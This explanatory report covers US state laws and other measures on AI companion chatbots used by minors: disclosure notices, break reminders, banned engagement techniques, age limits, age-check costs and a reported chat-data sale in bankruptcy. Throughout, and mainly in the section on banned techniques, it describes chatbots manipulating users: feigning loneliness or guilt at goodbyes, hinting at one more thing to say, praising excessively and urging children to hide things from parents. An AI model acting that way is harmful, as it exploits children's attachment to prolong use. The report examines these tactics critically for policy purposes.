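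Changing how the chatbot talks may therefore do more than adding a notice. In the study of relational and transparent chatbots, adolescents felt less close to the one that was open in its replies about having no feelings. An hourly banner would not remove a message like "I missed you today." Washington's law would forbid statements that conflict with a notice that the chatbot isn't human, but it is unclear whether a claim to have missed someone conflicts with it. Oregon's law addresses such claims more directly by requiring companies to prevent statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence on the user.

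Notices can also come at a bad moment. A boy describing a panic attack may feel rebuffed by one. Gabbo's reminder to follow the guidelines was a similarly poor answer to "I love you". A four-year-old can't read a notice, so a toy would have to speak it. People also tend to stop noticing a message they see many times a day.

### Interrupting long sessions

A break reminder prompts the user to decide whether to continue. Lawmakers have set fairly long intervals between reminders. An earlier draft of the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546* required a reminder every hour, but the final law requires one only every three hours. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that set the interval at two hours of continuous use. The draft also required companion services to offer an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when the user asked to leave.

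Suppose a 15-year-old chats with a character for four hours a day in twelve 20-minute sessions, before school, between lessons and in bed. A classmate spends the same four hours in one sitting on a Sunday.

California requires reminders for "continuing" interactions, but Gluck points out that the law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to reset the clock. Oregon's wording is "every three hours of interaction", which could mean three hours in total. The table is based on the assumptions that a pause resets the clock in California, that time is added up across the day's sessions in Oregon, and that each session counts as a new interaction in Washington.

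| | California: break reminders | Oregon: break reminders | Washington: break reminders | Washington: "not human" notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve 20-minute sessions | 0 | 1, after the ninth session | 0 | 12 |
| One four-hour session | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If Oregon's courts interpreted "three hours" as three uninterrupted hours, the first teenager would get no break reminder in any of the three states.

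A child who opens a chatbot app twelve times a day is more likely to form a habit than a classmate who opens it once. A reminder late in a long session doesn't address the cue that led the child to open the app. A company could reduce how often she opens it by stopping notifications, dropping daily rewards or showing her how many times she has opened it that day. If the problem is lost sleep, making the app unavailable overnight would be more direct.

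Judging by the records from the parental monitoring app, few children use chatbots for three hours in a day, let alone in one sitting. A three-hour reminder will therefore reach only a few children, though they may well include some of those who are struggling most.

Session counts can mislead, because a child who opens twelve short chats may be asking twelve questions about algebra. A high count is therefore a poor reason to lock her out automatically, though it is a reason to ask her about her use. Counting sessions also requires the company to track her use across devices and keep more data about her.

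No published study appears to have tested whether break reminders reduce children's use of chatbots. The closest evidence comes from social media and video games. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which subtle prompts in casual, non-judgemental language helped teenagers use social media more deliberately, and studies in which video game players were less frustrated if they could pause or save their progress before leaving. These findings suggest that the wording and timing of reminders matter. A reminder in the middle of a story is easy to dismiss, and stopping is easier at the end of a scene.

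### Banning particular techniques

Oregon and Washington also regulate what chatbots may do to keep minors talking. Washington's law names eight techniques. Researchers have seen chatbots do things similar to most of them, but the evidence that they increase use is much stronger for some techniques than for others.

| Technique named in Washington's law | Evidence that it increases use |
|---|---|
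| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or company | Apps send such messages, but the studies of them didn't measure whether users came back |
| Excessive praise meant to build attachment or prolong use | Adults were more willing to reuse a chatbot that approved of their behaviour than one that disapproved |
| Imitating a romantic partner | Chats ran longer after romantic messages, but romance may not have been the cause |
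| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave or cut down | In experiments, adults sent more messages before leaving |
| Promoting isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | No known experiment |
| Encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults | No known experiment |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | Some AI toys did this to adult testers, but nobody measured the effect on children |
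| Asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | Individual users describe paying, but there is no known experiment |

Some of these bans are justified without evidence about use. For example, it is wrong for a chatbot to tell an 11-year-old to hide something from her parents, even if she never uses it again.

The lists may not cover the tactic that prolonged chats most in the farewell experiments, which was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Oregon's ban on emotional appeals at parting doesn't seem to apply, because the hint expresses no distress and arouses no guilt. Washington's might, since its eight techniques are only examples of a wider category, but that category includes only techniques that start or prolong "an emotional relationship". A company could therefore lose little engagement by removing every sad goodbye if it kept the hint.

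Oregon has the clearest rule on rewards. Companies must try to prevent a companion from giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent. The words "or otherwise" extend the rule to predictable rewards, such as a coin given at the same time every day. But a plaintiff has to show that the reward was given for one of those purposes. A company could argue that daily coins are only meant to be fun, and the case might then depend on its internal documents.

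California considered a similar rule. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of SB 243 required reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement. The enacted law has no such rule.

The three laws regulate how a chatbot behaves, but none forbids a company to train a model on engagement or to release whichever version brings most users back. Behaviour is easier for regulators to check, because they can test a chatbot by saying goodbye to it 200 times but can't readily inspect its training. However, training can produce a new tactic that none of the laws lists. The European Union's AI Act is broader. It prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This could cover new tactics,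 but proving significant harm is much harder than finding a forbidden sentence in a chat log.

The main objection in the United States is free speech. Gluck warns that rules about chatbot behavior may raise concerns under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict expression. A required notice that a chatbot is a machine states a plain fact about a product, and courts have generally been more willing to accept such requirements than bans on expression. A ban on simulated loneliness is more open to challenge, because the same words could appear in a novel that any teenager may borrow from a library. The states can reply that a chatbot responds to a particular child as she tries to leave, which a novel can't do. Washington's law, unlike Oregon's, has a clause that would preserve the rest of it if a court struck down one part.

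Vague wording is a more practical difficulty. Gluck notes that the ban on discouraging breaks could cover many kinds of engagement, which makes it hard for companies to know what is allowed. The term "excessive praise" is just as unclear. If a tutoring chatbot praises a girl for sticking with a hard problem, she may come back because of it. Companies unsure of the limit might make their chatbots colder than the law requires.

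### Excluding minors

Age limits take the simplest approach to preventing a habit, which is to keep children from using the product. Character.AI had accepted users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. It also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Teenagers kept access to other features, including videos, stories and streams made with the characters, according to a guide by Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

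It isn't known how well the restriction worked. Child safety advocates praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, says that signing up with a false age is easy and that young people still get in. It describes this evidence as anecdotal, and some of it comes from characters and chats that young people share on TikTok. A proper test would compare teenagers' sleep, mood and total chatbot use, including on other apps, before and after the change.

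Teenagers' public reactions to the ban were mixed. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes one Reddit user who was angry about it but also happy because "my addiction might be over finally". Another was disappointed but thought the decision was right. Namvarpour and colleagues cite reports of confusion, distress and withdrawal, and expert warnings that suddenly removing the chatbots could harm teenagers who relied on them every day. These reactions come from people who chose to speak up, so they may not be typical.

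The loss of support is a serious objection to restricting use. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers, found that emotional support and companionship was the benefit teenagers described most often. One teenager realized while talking with a chatbot that what had seemed to be bullying was sexual assault. In the larger collection of Reddit posts, one writer said the app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out. Others wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual content, but not a full ban.

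These accounts don't establish that the support was good for the teenagers, but they show that some will feel its loss. Losing access is likely to do the most harm to those who already rely on a character, while a child who has never used the app loses much less. A company could therefore refuse new accounts to minors at once but give those who already have accounts several months to cut down, instead of the less than four weeks that Character.AI allowed, and help them find a person to talk to.

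Some teenagers will move to other products. In the Reddit posts, users described copying old conversations to another account, and one built a replacement for an app because they couldn't stand waiting for access. Another thought that a character recreated on a different service wouldn't feel like the same companion. Attachment to a particular character may therefore keep some users from switching, but a teenager who mainly wants company can still use an assistant as a companion. If teenagers shut out by a careful company move to a careless one, they may be no safer on average.

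Rules that apply to the whole market would reduce this problem. The GUARD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in October 2025, proposed barring minors from AI companions and requiring companies to check every user's age. Australia's codes on age-restricted material, which began to apply to chatbots in March 2026, are narrower. They require age checks where a chatbot can produce content such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm, but they don't limit how often or how long a child chats. The US Federal Trade Commission addressed engagement more directly in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement. An inquiry like this can lead to enforcement, but it doesn't itself require companies to change their products.

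### What age checks cost

A company can't exclude children without checking adults too. Suppose an app has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its software identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It catches 90,000 minors, misses 10,000 and flags 45,000 adults. One in three flagged users is an adult who has to show their face or an identity document to get back in. Loosening the check would spare some adults but let more minors through.

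Some people would rather leave a platform than submit to a face check. One of the Reddit users did so after being put in a restricted mode and asked for a check, because they feared hackers might identify them. A teenager who is exploring their gender or describing abuse at home may be able to talk only because they are anonymous.

Such data can be put up for sale when a company goes bankrupt. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 30 November, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the company planned to sell the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale also included location-related data and the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged, some of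 them meant to protect children in distress.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The proposed contract didn't limit how the buyer could use or resell the data. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that users had written as minors, and that any buyer would have to keep the safeguards that companion chatbot laws require.

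On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. It said the buyer would keep the platform running and that under-18s' accounts and associated data would not transfer. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

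This is a much better outcome for minors than the original plan, but it may not protect everyone who confided in a character as a child. A woman who wrote her chats at 15 and is now 18 has an adult account. A 14-year-old who gave a false birth year also counts as an adult unless the company's checks caught him. The company doesn't say in its announcement whether it will delete the data it holds back.

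### Making it easier to leave

Namvarpour and colleagues think forced exits can cause shock instead of relief, and they propose designs that help teenagers leave by choice. They call their proposals CARE, after four principles they drew from the 318 posts about Character.AI and earlier design research.

*Comprehensive needs* means planning for people's actual reasons for using a chatbot. Character.AI described itself as interactive entertainment, but among teenagers who came to rely on it, emotional reasons for starting were more common. The researchers want companies to involve teenagers and mental health professionals from the beginning, and to test what happens when a conversation goes badly.

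*Attachment-awareness* means recognizing that some children may have no kind parent or friend to turn to. Turning such a child away with a standard message could make her feel more alone.

*Respectful empathy* means being supportive without pretending to have feelings. For example, a chatbot might credit a boy for continuing to work on a difficult assignment without claiming to be proud of him.

*Ease of exit* means letting conversations reach a natural end and letting users save their place. The researchers also suggest personal time limits, occasional encouragement to see friends, peer support groups and a clear explanation before the company removes a character.

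In their follow-up, Namvarpour and colleagues also recommend giving users control over what the chatbot remembers and the right to take their data elsewhere. They advise companies not to use a chatbot's attentive replies to exploit vulnerable users or prolong a conversation.

Nobody has tested CARE as a whole. The best support for it is that many of the teenagers already wanted to use Character.AI less and were asking strangers how. A tool that helps people keep to their own limits is likely to meet less resistance than a lock set by someone else. But some posts came from teenagers who had repeatedly deleted the app and returned, and a limit they can switch off may be too weak for them.

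Some of the proposals could also increase use. Saving a story makes it easier for a child to close the app at bedtime, but it also gives the child a reason to reopen the app in the morning. A chatbot that remembers a girl's progress may make her feel valued, which is also how companion apps keep users. Moving a character to another service would spare its user some grief, but the new service might be less careful. Companies would have to measure each feature's effect on use over several weeks, because a feature that shortens one session could lead to more sessions the next day.
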